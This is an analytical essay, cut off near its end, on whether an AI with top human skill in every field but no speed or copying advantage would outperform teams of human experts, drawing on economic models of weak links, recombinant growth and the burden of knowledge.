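# Would a system with top human skill in every field be qualitatively superhuman?

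## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as qualitatively superhuman?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system far above human level across virtually all of them. A system that matches the best human expert in every field but surpasses none of them falls somewhere between the two, and people who forecast AI disagree about what it could do. Some expect it to be vastly superhuman already, because expertise in different fields compounds when one mind holds all of it. Others expect it to do roughly what a well-run team of experts can do, or think AI's big advantages come from speed and copying and have little to do with breadth.

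A hypothetical AI system, here called the uniform expert, isolates the disagreement. It is as good as the best living human in every field of intellectual work, including oncology, chip design, law and mathematics, but no better in any of them. On a question that belongs wholly to oncology, for example, it does only as well as the top oncologist. It thinks at human speed, and only one copy of it exists.

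Nobody is likely to build a system with exactly top human skill in every field. Real AI systems are uneven, or "jagged" as people often call it, with ability far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that current models already surpass humans in many respects, so the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. The hypothetical uniform expert excludes those peaks, along with speed and copying, so any remaining advantage must come from breadth.

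Much depends on what counts as a field. Oncology and chip design are both fields, but if designing a chip that detects tumours is one too, the definition caps the uniform expert at the level of the best person now doing it, which settles the question by definition. So "field" has to mean an ordinary specialism that people train in for years, and tasks that draw on several specialisms have to stay uncapped. Skill at spotting connections between subjects is a harder case. Some people are plainly better at it than others, so presumably there is a best living practitioner, and the fair reading is that the uniform expert is exactly as good at it as that person. But the uniform expert can apply that skill to every subject, having mastered them all, while the human has mastered only a few.

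### Three bars

"Superhuman" is a loose word. The essay *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* uses an old example, CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia that did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Whether that made it superhuman depends on whether the word means better than the average person, the average expert, all but the very best, or everyone. All of those readings compare the machine with individuals, though, and a good deal of the hardest human work comes from organisations. Nobody designs a modern processor alone. It helps to separate three bars:

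- The first bar is beating every individual.
- The second bar is beating a coordinated team of top experts at equal speed.
- The third bar is doing what no human organisation could do in practical time.

The uniform expert passes the first bar by construction. Some invented scores, with 100 for the best living human in each field, show why.

| | Oncology | Chip design | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
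| Best oncologist | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Best chip designer | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Best lawyer | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| All three as a team, each on their own subject | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uniform expert | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No single person's row matches the bottom row. More generally, if *a*(*h*, *i*) is the ability of person *h* in field *i*, the uniform expert's ability in field *i* is the maximum of *a*(*h*, *i*) over all living people. The uniform expert is therefore at least as good as anyone in every field, and strictly better than any given person in at least one, unless somebody leads the world in everything. "Beating" here means beating overall, since within a single field the uniform expert only ties with the best person.

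The bottom two rows are identical, so the dispute begins only at the second bar. A list of abilities doesn't show what separates the uniform expert from the team. One possible difference is coordination loss, which is what a team loses, compared with its members' pooled abilities, through communication, misunderstanding and poor division of work. A single mind avoids this loss. In a team, the oncologist has to explain tumour biology to the chip designer, who may misunderstand it, and neither may know what to ask the other.

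The team has an advantage too, and it is easy to overlook: it has more heads. Two hundred experts working 2,000 hours a year put in 400,000 hours of thought. One copy at human speed, working around the clock, puts in 8,760, about a forty-sixth as much. Extra people don't add output in proportion, so the real handicap is probably a good deal smaller than 46 to 1. Still, on a large project the uniform expert has to get far more out of each hour to clear the second bar. (Running one copy per team member would level the hours, but then copying does part of the work.)

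People who think breadth makes the difference usually have compounding in mind, where skills held together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. Compounding isn't enough to pass the second bar, because a team also holds its skills together to some extent. If oncology and chip design multiply each other's value, they will also do so in a good joint laboratory. The uniform expert has an advantage over the team only to the extent that skills compound better inside one head than across several.

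A system is qualitatively superhuman if it passes the second bar by a wide margin or passes the third. Covering more fields than one person can is not enough. "Wide" has no natural numerical threshold. The phrase "in practical time" matters because people with unlimited time could match almost anything, if only by first inventing an ASI and then using it to solve the task, a route Genewein and colleagues point out.

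Recognising such a system could also be difficult. Manheim observes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that humans and AI systems both score perfectly on many tests, so those tests can't distinguish human from strongly superhuman performance. Chess avoids this problem because games have winners, so people don't conclude that an engine is wrong when it recommends a move that a grandmaster thinks is wrong. In a field where the best humans fall far short of perfection and no objective measure exists, experts might not be able to tell a good plan they don't understand from a bad one. The most convincing evidence about the second and third bars will therefore tend to come from a biased sample of intellectual work, namely work that someone can check, such as proofs, working code and experiments with clear outcomes.

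### Which kind of superintelligence could breadth supply?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum). A collective superintelligence is made of a great many smaller intellects whose combined performance, over many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). This last definition is close to circular, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* gives a more usable one, in which a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual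 tasks that humans in practice cannot.

The uniform expert thinks at human pace, so its breadth doesn't make it faster. Breadth does give it about half of what a collective has. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts for many intellects to complete in parallel, and it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. The uniform expert has the coverage of a large collective and, in a sense, ideal organisation, because all its specialists are the same mind, but it can't divide work among many minds. One would therefore expect it to do worst against a human team on work that splits cleanly, like screening ten thousand compounds, and best on work that can't be split.

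That leaves quality. If breadth compounds, a system with no advantage in any single field can still do things that humans in practice can't. This isn't contradictory. The best living poet who speaks only Japanese and the best who speaks only Portuguese can't translate a poem together, but one person who speaks both languages can. It is unclear how much of science, engineering and strategy is like translation, and how much is like building a house, where the plumber and the electrician need to agree on very little.

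The difference between a collective and a single superior mind may also be a matter of degree. Bostrom thinks it at least conceivable that the internet could go from being the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" to housing a unified intellect. The uniform expert is the extreme case, a team so tightly integrated that it no longer has members. On this view, whether it meets the second bar depends on how much integration adds to the same set of skills.

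### Where forecasters place the uniform expert

Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. By a "collective" they mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. Assuming good coordination removes much of the advantage that a single mind would have over a poorly coordinated group.

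The paper's more concrete test is that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should finish perhaps ten times sooner. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology prevents them from building an ASI to solve the problem. Ten thousand experts, the lowest reading of "tens of thousands", would put in 200 million hours if each worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years. A single copy of the uniform expert has 8,760 hours in one year, so each of its hours would have to be worth about 23,000 expert hours. Even if large groups have steeply diminishing returns, breadth alone seems unlikely to close that gap on most problems, though it might on a few where ten thousand specialists would never have found the right combination of ideas.

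In a short remark, the paper says that a system matching human experts over a wide range of work, without surpassing them, would arguably also count as a kind of superintelligence. It places such a system between AGI and ASI, as it defines them, and draws no finer distinctions because the study doesn't need them. The paper's measure of intelligence helps explain this placement. The paper treats intelligence as a continuum based on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Breadth directly raises an average, so a system at top-expert level in every field would score well above the median human even if its skills never interacted. A high place on the continuum is therefore no evidence that skills compound.

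A different yardstick appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of when AI will reach a series of capability milestones. One milestone is the Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The uniform expert is the weakest system that would satisfy this definition. A later milestone is ASI, where the gap between the system and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. If *m* is the median professional's ability at some task, *b* the best human's and *s* the system's, the requirement is

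*s* − *b* = 2(*b* − *m*).

On a scale where the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 1, an ASI has to reach 3. The uniform expert is at 1, so it has none of the lead over the best human that the definition requires. In the model, a system needs further AI progress to get from 1 to 3.

The AI Futures Project pictures a TED-AI that could fully automate 95% of the jobs Americans do remotely, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It would only have to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power, but even that implies many copies. The project warns that its translation from skill at AI research to general capability is very rough.

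The two sources exclude the uniform expert from ASI for unrelated reasons. Genewein and colleagues compare a system's results with those of a huge organisation, and breadth could in principle help to produce such results. The AI Futures definition is about depth of skill on each task. If the tasks are all specialised, no amount of compounding could turn a TED-AI into an ASI, even if it were curing diseases that no hospital had been able to cure. A forecaster who says that expert parity "is not yet superintelligence" may be predicting what such a system could do or just applying a definition.

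The best-known popular picture of advanced AI goes well beyond top human skill in every field. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of instances of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The model could work alone for days or weeks and operate anything a person can operate through a computer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats the definition and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, who take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. Because such a country would have depth, speed and numbers as well as breadth, one can't attribute its achievements to breadth without further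 argument.

### Four positions

Amodei's discussion of biology comes closest to the view that breadth compounds. Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people could often have made them years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei concludes that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting for scientists who are "smarter and better at making connections" across what biology already knows. This argument about recombination, or making new ideas by joining existing ones, only partly supports the compounding view, because the connections lie mostly within one science and being "smarter" is a separate advantage that the uniform expert lacks. Thousands of people also knew enough biology to see how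 CRISPR could be used, so a lack of breadth may not be what delayed the discovery.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay and newsletter AI as Normal Technology lend support to the view that a system expert in every field would be equivalent to a good human team. They treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss such a system, but they hold that there are few real-world cognitive tasks on which AI can far outperform humans, as it does in chess. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. In forecasting, they think a trained team with simple software is already nearly as accurate as the data allow. They also attribute human ability to the mastery of tools, including AI,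 rather than to biology, so the human team they have in mind is stronger than one limited to the technology of 2010.

On another view, weak links and real-world limits hold any such system back. A weak-link task is one whose worst-performed part limits the result. The uniform expert has no weak field, so its weak links would lie outside its own mind. Amodei, though optimistic, lists five such factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of chaotic systems, constraints from humans (laws, habits, clinical-trial rules) and physical law. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and more intelligence would not obviously help. Amodei expects that even millions of fast copies would need five to ten years to make 50 to 100 years of biological progress, and is very sceptical that they could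 make 100 years of progress in one. If that is right, a single copy at human speed can hardly do better. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They say many limits on AI's power are external, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design, and they regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The economist Tamay Besiroglu, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion.

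Finally, some attribute superhuman ability to the advantages of being software. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay written with help from Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, says that people fixate on how smart an individual model will be and overlook collective advantages that "have nothing to do with raw IQ". AI systems can be copied, and they can pass on what they learn without years of teaching. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay is roughly right about how such firms will work. The essay treats breadth as a by-product of copying. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over thousands of copies, so it may as well give each copy a doctorate's worth of knowledge in every relevant field. But Patel also expects the copies to specialise heavily in function and complex skills, and Amodei suggests that groups of copies might be tuned for particular tasks.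 If they are right, a data centre full of narrow specialists could pass the third bar, while a single system with expert skill in every field struggled to keep up with a good laboratory.

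## Do skills add up, multiply, or wait on the weakest one?

Whether having top skill in every field adds extra value depends on how the parts of a piece of work combine into a result. If they add up, a system with all those skills is worth about as much as the skills taken separately. If they multiply, or if the worst part limits the whole result, having every skill is worth far more than having most of them.

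Social psychologists worked out the basic cases while studying groups. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, related what a group can achieve to its task as well as its members, and in 1972 classified tasks by how the members' performances combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, explain the main types with examples. Pulling a weight is additive, so the group's potential is the sum of what its members can pull alone. Solving a problem is disjunctive because the group must choose one answer, so its potential is that of its best member. Climbing a mountain on one rope is conjunctive because the party moves only as fast as its slowest climber. Adding people raises a group's potential proportionally on an additive task and by less and less on a disjunctive one. On a conjunctive task,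 extra people tend to lower it, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone weak.

Steiner's types describe groups of people, but they apply just as well to one person's skills if we replace the members of the group with the parts of a project. A conjunctive task then becomes a weak-link task.

Economists have a harsher rule. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Kremer treats production as a chain of *n* tasks. A worker's skill *q* at a task is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive the worker's handling. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely, or the certainty of losing 5% of its value. Leaving capital aside, expected output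 is

*y* = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *V* is the output when everyone performs perfectly. If skill halves in two of the tasks, say maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, however good the other work is. Each skill is also worth more when the others are high, because the gain from raising *q*₁ is *V* times the product of all the rest. This is compounding in an exact form. Kremer also assumes that numbers can't make up for quality within one chain, so two mediocre chefs don't equal a good one.

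### A project with five parts

Suppose a project has five parts, each from a different field, and the best living human at each part scores 1.0 on it. A specialist scores 1.0 on one part and 0.3 on the other four, while a system with top human skill in every field scores 1.0 on all five.

If the scores average, the specialist gets 0.44 and the uniform expert leads 2.3-fold. If the weakest part decides, the specialist gets 0.3 and the lead is 3.3-fold. If the scores multiply, the specialist gets 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, and the lead is about 123-fold. (If only the best part counted, the two would tie.)

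It helps to watch what happens as the specialist brings the weak parts up to 1.0 one at a time.

| Parts at top level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores average | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Weakest part decides | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Scores multiply | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Under averaging, each new field adds 0.14. Under the other two rules, the fifth field alone adds 0.70, because a system with top skill in four fields and a bad weakness in the fifth still scores only 0.30. On work that follows either of those two rules, one therefore can't judge a uniform expert by testing a system that is weak in just one field.

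The 123 looks like strong support for the view that breadth makes a system superhuman. To see where it comes from, one needs a more general formula, the constant-elasticity function, which economists use because it covers all these rules. It starts with a generalised average of the scores,

*M* = [(*q*₁ʳ + *q*₂ʳ + … + *q*ₙʳ) / *n*]^(1/*r*)

and then raises the average to a power, *Y* = *M*ˢ. The number *r* sets how far strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. At *r* = 1, *M* is the ordinary average. As *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product), and as *r* goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. Going to plus infinity gives the highest score, which is the disjunctive case. The elasticity in the function's name is 1/(1 − *r*), a measure of how easily one input replaces another, and it stays the same whatever the scores are. The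 power *s* governs what happens when all the scores rise together. With *s* = 1, raising every score by 10% raises output by 10%. With *s* = 5 it raises output by 61%.

If *s* is 1, the uniform expert's lead in the example can't exceed 3.3 for any value of *r*, because an average never falls below the lowest score. The geometric mean gives a lead of only 2.6, less than the weak-link rule does. Kremer's product is the geometric mean raised to the fifth power, which turns 2.6 into 123. The huge lead comes almost entirely from increasing returns to skill rather than from the way the fields depend on each other. Much of Kremer's theory also works with decreasing returns, and Kremer calls the choice between them an empirical question that presumably has different answers in different industries.

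Increasing returns make most sense when the scores are probabilities. If each part can fail independently and any failure ruins the project, the chance of success is the product of the scores, and the specialist working alone succeeds about once in 123 attempts. The uniform expert is 123 times more likely to succeed, but success still means completing one project, which may be an ordinary result.

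Dividing the work into more parts doesn't enlarge the lead either. Ten parts with the same scores would give a lead of over 50,000, but only if the work really could go wrong in ten places. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can be counted as one task with a *q* of 0.97 or three tasks with a *q* of about 0.99 each, and the product is the same. A car has more tasks than a bicycle because more things can go wrong with it.

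People also work around their weak skills, most obviously by getting help from someone else. A biologist who is bad at statistics can instead use standard software, copy a method from a published study or redesign the experiment so that it needs less statistics. The economics paper *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links*, about income differences between countries, reports that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than one might expect, partly because of such substitution.

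### Five specialists instead of one

The uniform expert's advantage shrinks when it is compared with a team. Without coordination losses, five specialists who each do their own part tie with the uniform expert under every rule above, including Kremer's.

That works only if the project is divisible. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that even a roped party can climb faster than its slowest member would alone, if the better climbers go ahead on the hard passages, fix ropes and help the others up. If the scores are probabilities that multiply, and each of the five specialists has to attempt the whole project alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%. Dividing the work among them raises that to 100%, minus any coordination loss.

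Suppose that 90% of the project's value survives each handoff. After four handoffs, one between each specialist and the next, the team keeps 66% of the value and the uniform expert leads 1.5-fold. After 20 handoffs the team keeps 12%, and the lead is 8.2-fold. Other assumptions give other leads:

| Value kept at each handoff | 4 handoffs | 20 handoffs | 50 handoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
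| 95% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 8.2 | 194 |

The uniform expert has a large lead when compared with an individual, or with a team whose work passes between people many times. At 90% per handoff, a team needs about 46 handoffs to fall as far behind as the lone specialist did in the multiplying case. Some projects plausibly require that many. If a project's chip and its biology each have to change whenever the other does, five people passing the design around would already make about 20 handoffs in four rounds. Engineers who agree on a bridge's loads at the start need far fewer.

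The 90% figure is invented, and experiments such as those in *The Task Space* show that the losses and gains from working together vary greatly with the task. The formula also understates how well teams can do, because it assumes that nobody repairs the losses as they accumulate, but a handoff gives someone else a chance to notice a mistake. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers inspect what they receive and stop working on defective items, as when Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if an assistant's figure was acceptable.

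Groups score poorly partly because of how psychologists measure their performance. *Group Size* (Jorgensen, 1973) used Steiner's formula, in which actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use a later version that adds process gains, since members may try harder or think better together. But they explain that coordination can only reduce productivity relative to potential, because the definition of potential already assumes that the group combines its members' contributions perfectly. Some researchers dispute that definition.

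Scoring the best human at 1.0 also overstates what the uniform expert can do. Top experts often fail at hard tasks, and a team can assign a backup. Kremer gives the example of a second pilot who takes over if the first one fails. Suppose the best human has an 80% chance of getting each part right. The uniform expert then completes all five parts with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Ten experts, two to a part, get each part right 96% of the time if their failures are independent and somebody can tell which attempt worked. They complete the project 82% of the time. If each of four handoffs preserves 90% of the project's value, they still get 53% of it on average, 1.6 times what the uniform expert gets. The uniform expert can also try again, but this takes time, and it is likely to repeat its own mistake. Teams can make better estimates too. In the compensatory tasks described in the lecture notes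 *Task performance*, a group averages its members' judgements and does better than most of them because averaging reduces errors.

Real teams seldom consist of the best person in every field, but Kremer's model gives a reason to expect very strong teams wherever skills multiply. A firm whose other workers are all excellent gains the most from one more excellent worker and will bid the most for that person, so people of similar skill end up together. But it is hard for them to find each other. Fred Astaire came from Omaha, Nebraska, and Ginger Rogers from Independence, Missouri, and they had to go to New York to meet. The uniform expert doesn't need to find teammates, which is an advantage over most actual teams, but the team in the second bar has already assembled.

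### Searching for combinations

In the five-part project, everybody knew from the start which fields were needed. In recombination, one has to search for the useful combination. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, while someone who has mastered three fields has only three pairs and one triple to search.

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models research as the crossing of old ideas, much as an agricultural station crosses plant varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes 1% of all pairs are viable. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds, then accelerates sharply, with each round adding far more ideas than all the earlier rounds combined.

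Counting viable ideas leaves out how much they differ in value. A light bulb matters because it is better than a candle. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) therefore treats each combination as a recipe whose value is a random draw, and assumes that people use only the best recipe they have found. Most recipes are bad, and the economist George Akerlof reportedly compared most combinations to "chicken ice cream". Jones combines the ingredients within a recipe using the constant-elasticity function, but removes its usual bonus for using more ingredients. More ingredients therefore help only by giving people more recipes to choose from.

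How much extra recipes help depends on how quickly very good ones become rare. If recipe values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share worth more than *x* is *e*⁻ˣ, so about one in 22,000 is worth more than 10. If they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, the share is 1/*x*², so one in 100 is worth more than 10. The expected value of the best of *K* independent draws is about ln *K* + 0.58 in the exponential case and about √(π*K*) in the Pareto case.

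| Candidates checked | Best find, exponential | Best find, Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (one per field) | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 4,950 (every pair) | 9.1 | 125 |
| 161,700 (every triple) | 12.6 | 713 |

The two columns use different scales, so what matters is how much each one grows. Going from single fields to triples multiplies the number of candidates by 1,617. In the exponential case the best find improves 2.4-fold, and in the Pareto case about 40-fold. (The Pareto averages owe a lot to rare jackpots. Half of all searches through the 4,950 pairs would find nothing worth more than about 85.)

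The two columns differ because their records differ in size, not frequency. Jones proves that after *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/*K*, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the exponential case, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, no matter how high the old one was. In the Pareto case, it is twice the old one on average. If the best idea so far is worth 10, the next record averages 11 in the exponential case and 20 in the Pareto case.

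With a normal distribution, progress is slower still. According to the psychohistory essay, it takes about six draws to beat a record one standard deviation above the mean, and more than three million to beat one five standard deviations above it. With a lognormal distribution, the rate of progress falls between those for the exponential and the Pareto.

If the tail is thick, a mind that can search all the pairs and triples should eventually find something far better than the separate fields offer, so breadth compounds. If the tail is thin, it finds something only moderately better, and even that advantage can disappear if cross-field ideas are worse on average. Suppose they are half as good on average as ideas within one field, which the chicken ice cream remark makes plausible. In the thin-tailed exponential case, the best of all 4,950 pairs is then worth 4.5, less than the 5.2 from searching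 the 100 fields separately. In the thick-tailed Pareto case, the best pair is still worth 62, compared with 18 from searching the fields separately.

Jones has some evidence on whether the real world has a thick or a thin tail. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, values follow a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail. Every record is then a proportional improvement, and a constant flow of records is enough for steady economic growth. With a thin tail, records are small and steady growth takes more and more of them. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fit Kortum's model. By 2019, however, the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, about half to foreigners. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would imply growth eight times as fast, and growth did not increase by anything like that much. The numbers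 of breakthrough patents and of academic papers have also risen a great deal.

This suggests a thin tail, though not very firmly. Changes in the law may mean that patents from 1980 and 2020 aren't comparable, and the number of breakthrough patents was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence also covers inventions of every kind, and ideas that join distant fields could have a thicker tail than the rest. Checking that requires data on unusual combinations.

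Jones's calculation also treats the draws as independent, but the 4,950 pairs come from only 100 fields. If oncology and chip design combine badly, oncology and circuit testing probably do too, so for now 4,950 is best read as an upper limit on the number of independent draws. Jones leaves correlated draws for later work but expects the result to hold where the correlation falls off quickly.

### Somebody has to test them

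Every row of the table assumes that somebody checks all the candidates. Weitzman's main conclusion was that once possible ideas are plentiful, growth is limited by the capacity to turn them into usable ones. In the psychohistory essay's example, each test costs $1 million, so the whole US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That would easily cover the 1.6 million possible ideas in round five but fall far short of the 153 million in round six, and from then on the testing budget alone would determine how many ideas get tested.

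The same thing happens to the uniform expert much earlier. With money for 1,000 tests chosen at random, the best find is worth 7.5 in the exponential case and 56 in the Pareto case, however many untested candidates remain. Someone with 46 fields already has 1,035 pairs, enough to use up the budget. Fields beyond that don't help even in the Pareto case, because they only add candidates that nobody will test.

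If the uniform expert has the judgement to tell promising triples from hopeless ones just by thinking, it can spend its 1,000 tests on the best of the 161,700 and get close to the bottom row of the table. Jones needs something like this for the economy as a whole, since *N* ingredients make 2ᴺ recipes and nobody could test them all. Jones suggests that people can reject a recipe like chicken ice cream at a glance, and points to chess grandmasters, who sort through huge numbers of lines and often find the move that a computer prefers. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly described invention as a process in which useless combinations never come to mind. As the psychohistory essay notes, Jones's steady growth depends on this first sorting using no resources. If it did use them, growth in the model would slow down.

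Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, are less optimistic about sorting through combinations of ideas. In their model, access to more knowledge always helps, but the ability to search combinations weakens as their number grows, and they doubt that AI could overcome this in the long run. With 266 ideas, there are about as many possible combinations as atoms in the observable universe. The argument rules out searching every combination, but it is much weaker evidence against searching more of them than people do now. According to Jones, Agrawal and colleagues assumed the weakening to keep growth from exploding.

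A team can also sort through combinations of fields, but its members have to talk to each other. Suppose 100 specialists, one per field, each work 2,000 hours a year and hold an hour-long meeting about each combination. They would get through all the pairs in about two and a half weeks and all the triples in 2.4 years. A single uniform expert thinking around the clock would match the team if it could judge a pair in about five minutes and a triple in about eight. At one minute per triple, it would finish the triples in 16 weeks, roughly eight times faster than the team. That pace seems possible for a mind that knows all three subjects, given how quickly people dismiss bad ideas in their own field. Combinations of four would take it seven and a half years at the same pace.

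The candidates that pass still need a proof, a prototype or a clinical trial. Where checking is quick, as in much of mathematics and software, a system that sorts candidates faster can keep most of its lead. A drug candidate has to wait for the same trial no matter how many minds produced it.

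## Why is nobody expert in everything, and do polymaths achieve more?

A mind that had mastered every field could search combinations of ideas that no specialist would think of, but no human has such a mind. People start life knowing nothing and learn slowly, so a year spent on oncology is a year not spent on chip design. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the recipe model) argues that progress makes broad mastery harder, because each generation of inventors has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything.

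People can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on others. For example, the engineer Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was possibly the only person in the world who did.

To test the theory, Jones used the 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999, and found the ages of about 56,000 inventors on a public birthday website. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The rate at which solo inventors switched technical fields between consecutive patents, which Jones used to measure specialisation,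 fell by about 6% per decade.

Some of this evidence is shaky. The inventors with known ages aren't a random sample, as Jones acknowledges, and the switching rate covers only people who applied for another patent within three years. Teams could also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper travel and phone calls.

The comparison between fields is more convincing, because a general improvement in communication wouldn't explain why fields differ. Jones counted the earlier patents in each patent's tree of citations (those it cites, those they cite, and so on) and took a big tree as a sign of deep underlying knowledge. In fields with deeper knowledge, inventors work in bigger teams and switch fields less. Drug patents average 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet in nearly every field, inventors get their first patent at about 29.

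Jones's model explains the similar ages by letting people choose their field. If one field demanded more study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so the total amount of study evens out across fields. An inventor who learns a breadth *b* of a field with depth *D* must absorb *b* × *D*. If everyone is willing to absorb the same amount, doubling *D* halves *b*. Later evidence fits this. Even a dissenting essay, *Against the burden of knowledge*, reports that authors in academic journals are getting older and that contributing to several fields is becoming rarer and less rewarding.

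All of this is about the effort learning takes. The theory doesn't imply that expert knowledge of a hundred fields would be useless to a mind that had it, and in the model, inventors with broader knowledge have more ideas.

Becoming expert in several fields would take less time if mastering one made the next much easier. This effect, called transfer, seems to be scarce at expert level. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), Daniel Kilov of the Australian National University reviews evidence that experts rely mostly on huge stores of patterns specific to their field. Surgeons' years of practice didn't predict how well they did on a virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery; only earlier practice on that simulator did. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.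 Chess experts remember real positions far better than beginners do, but they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble.

These findings help explain why a second field takes nearly as much work to master as the first. They also raise a doubt about the uniform expert, because a mind could hold a hundred separate stores of patterns without connecting them. Kilov describes a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up the army and attacking from several sides at once.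 In one version, only 3 of 15 solved the problem without a hint. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone solved it in one version, and 76% at least partly solved it in another.

So knowing both ideas isn't enough to notice the connection between them. The participants weren't experts in medicine or war, though, and Kilov argues that people need to know a subject well to recognise what kind of problem they are facing. Someone with top skill in both subjects would presumably notice it more often, but the experiment can't show how much more.

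### How rare would a human uniform expert be?

Nobody has counted the people who are top-class in ten fields at once, but a simple model shows what the number depends on. Suppose that each skill has a normal distribution in the population and that one shared factor, such as general ability, contributes to all of them. A person's level in skill *i* is then

*Xᵢ* = √*ρ* × *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Eᵢ*

where *Z* is the shared factor, *Eᵢ* is specific to the skill, and all of these are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two skills have correlation *ρ*. For people who share the same value *z* of the common factor, the skills are independent, so the chances of exceeding a threshold *c* multiply. Averaging over everyone gives the chance of exceeding it in all *k* skills:

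*P* = ∫ φ(*z*) × Φ((√*ρ* × *z* − *c*) / √(1 − *ρ*))ᵏ d*z*

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. For the top 1 in 1,000, *c* is 3.09. With ten skills and 8.2 billion people, the formula gives these results:

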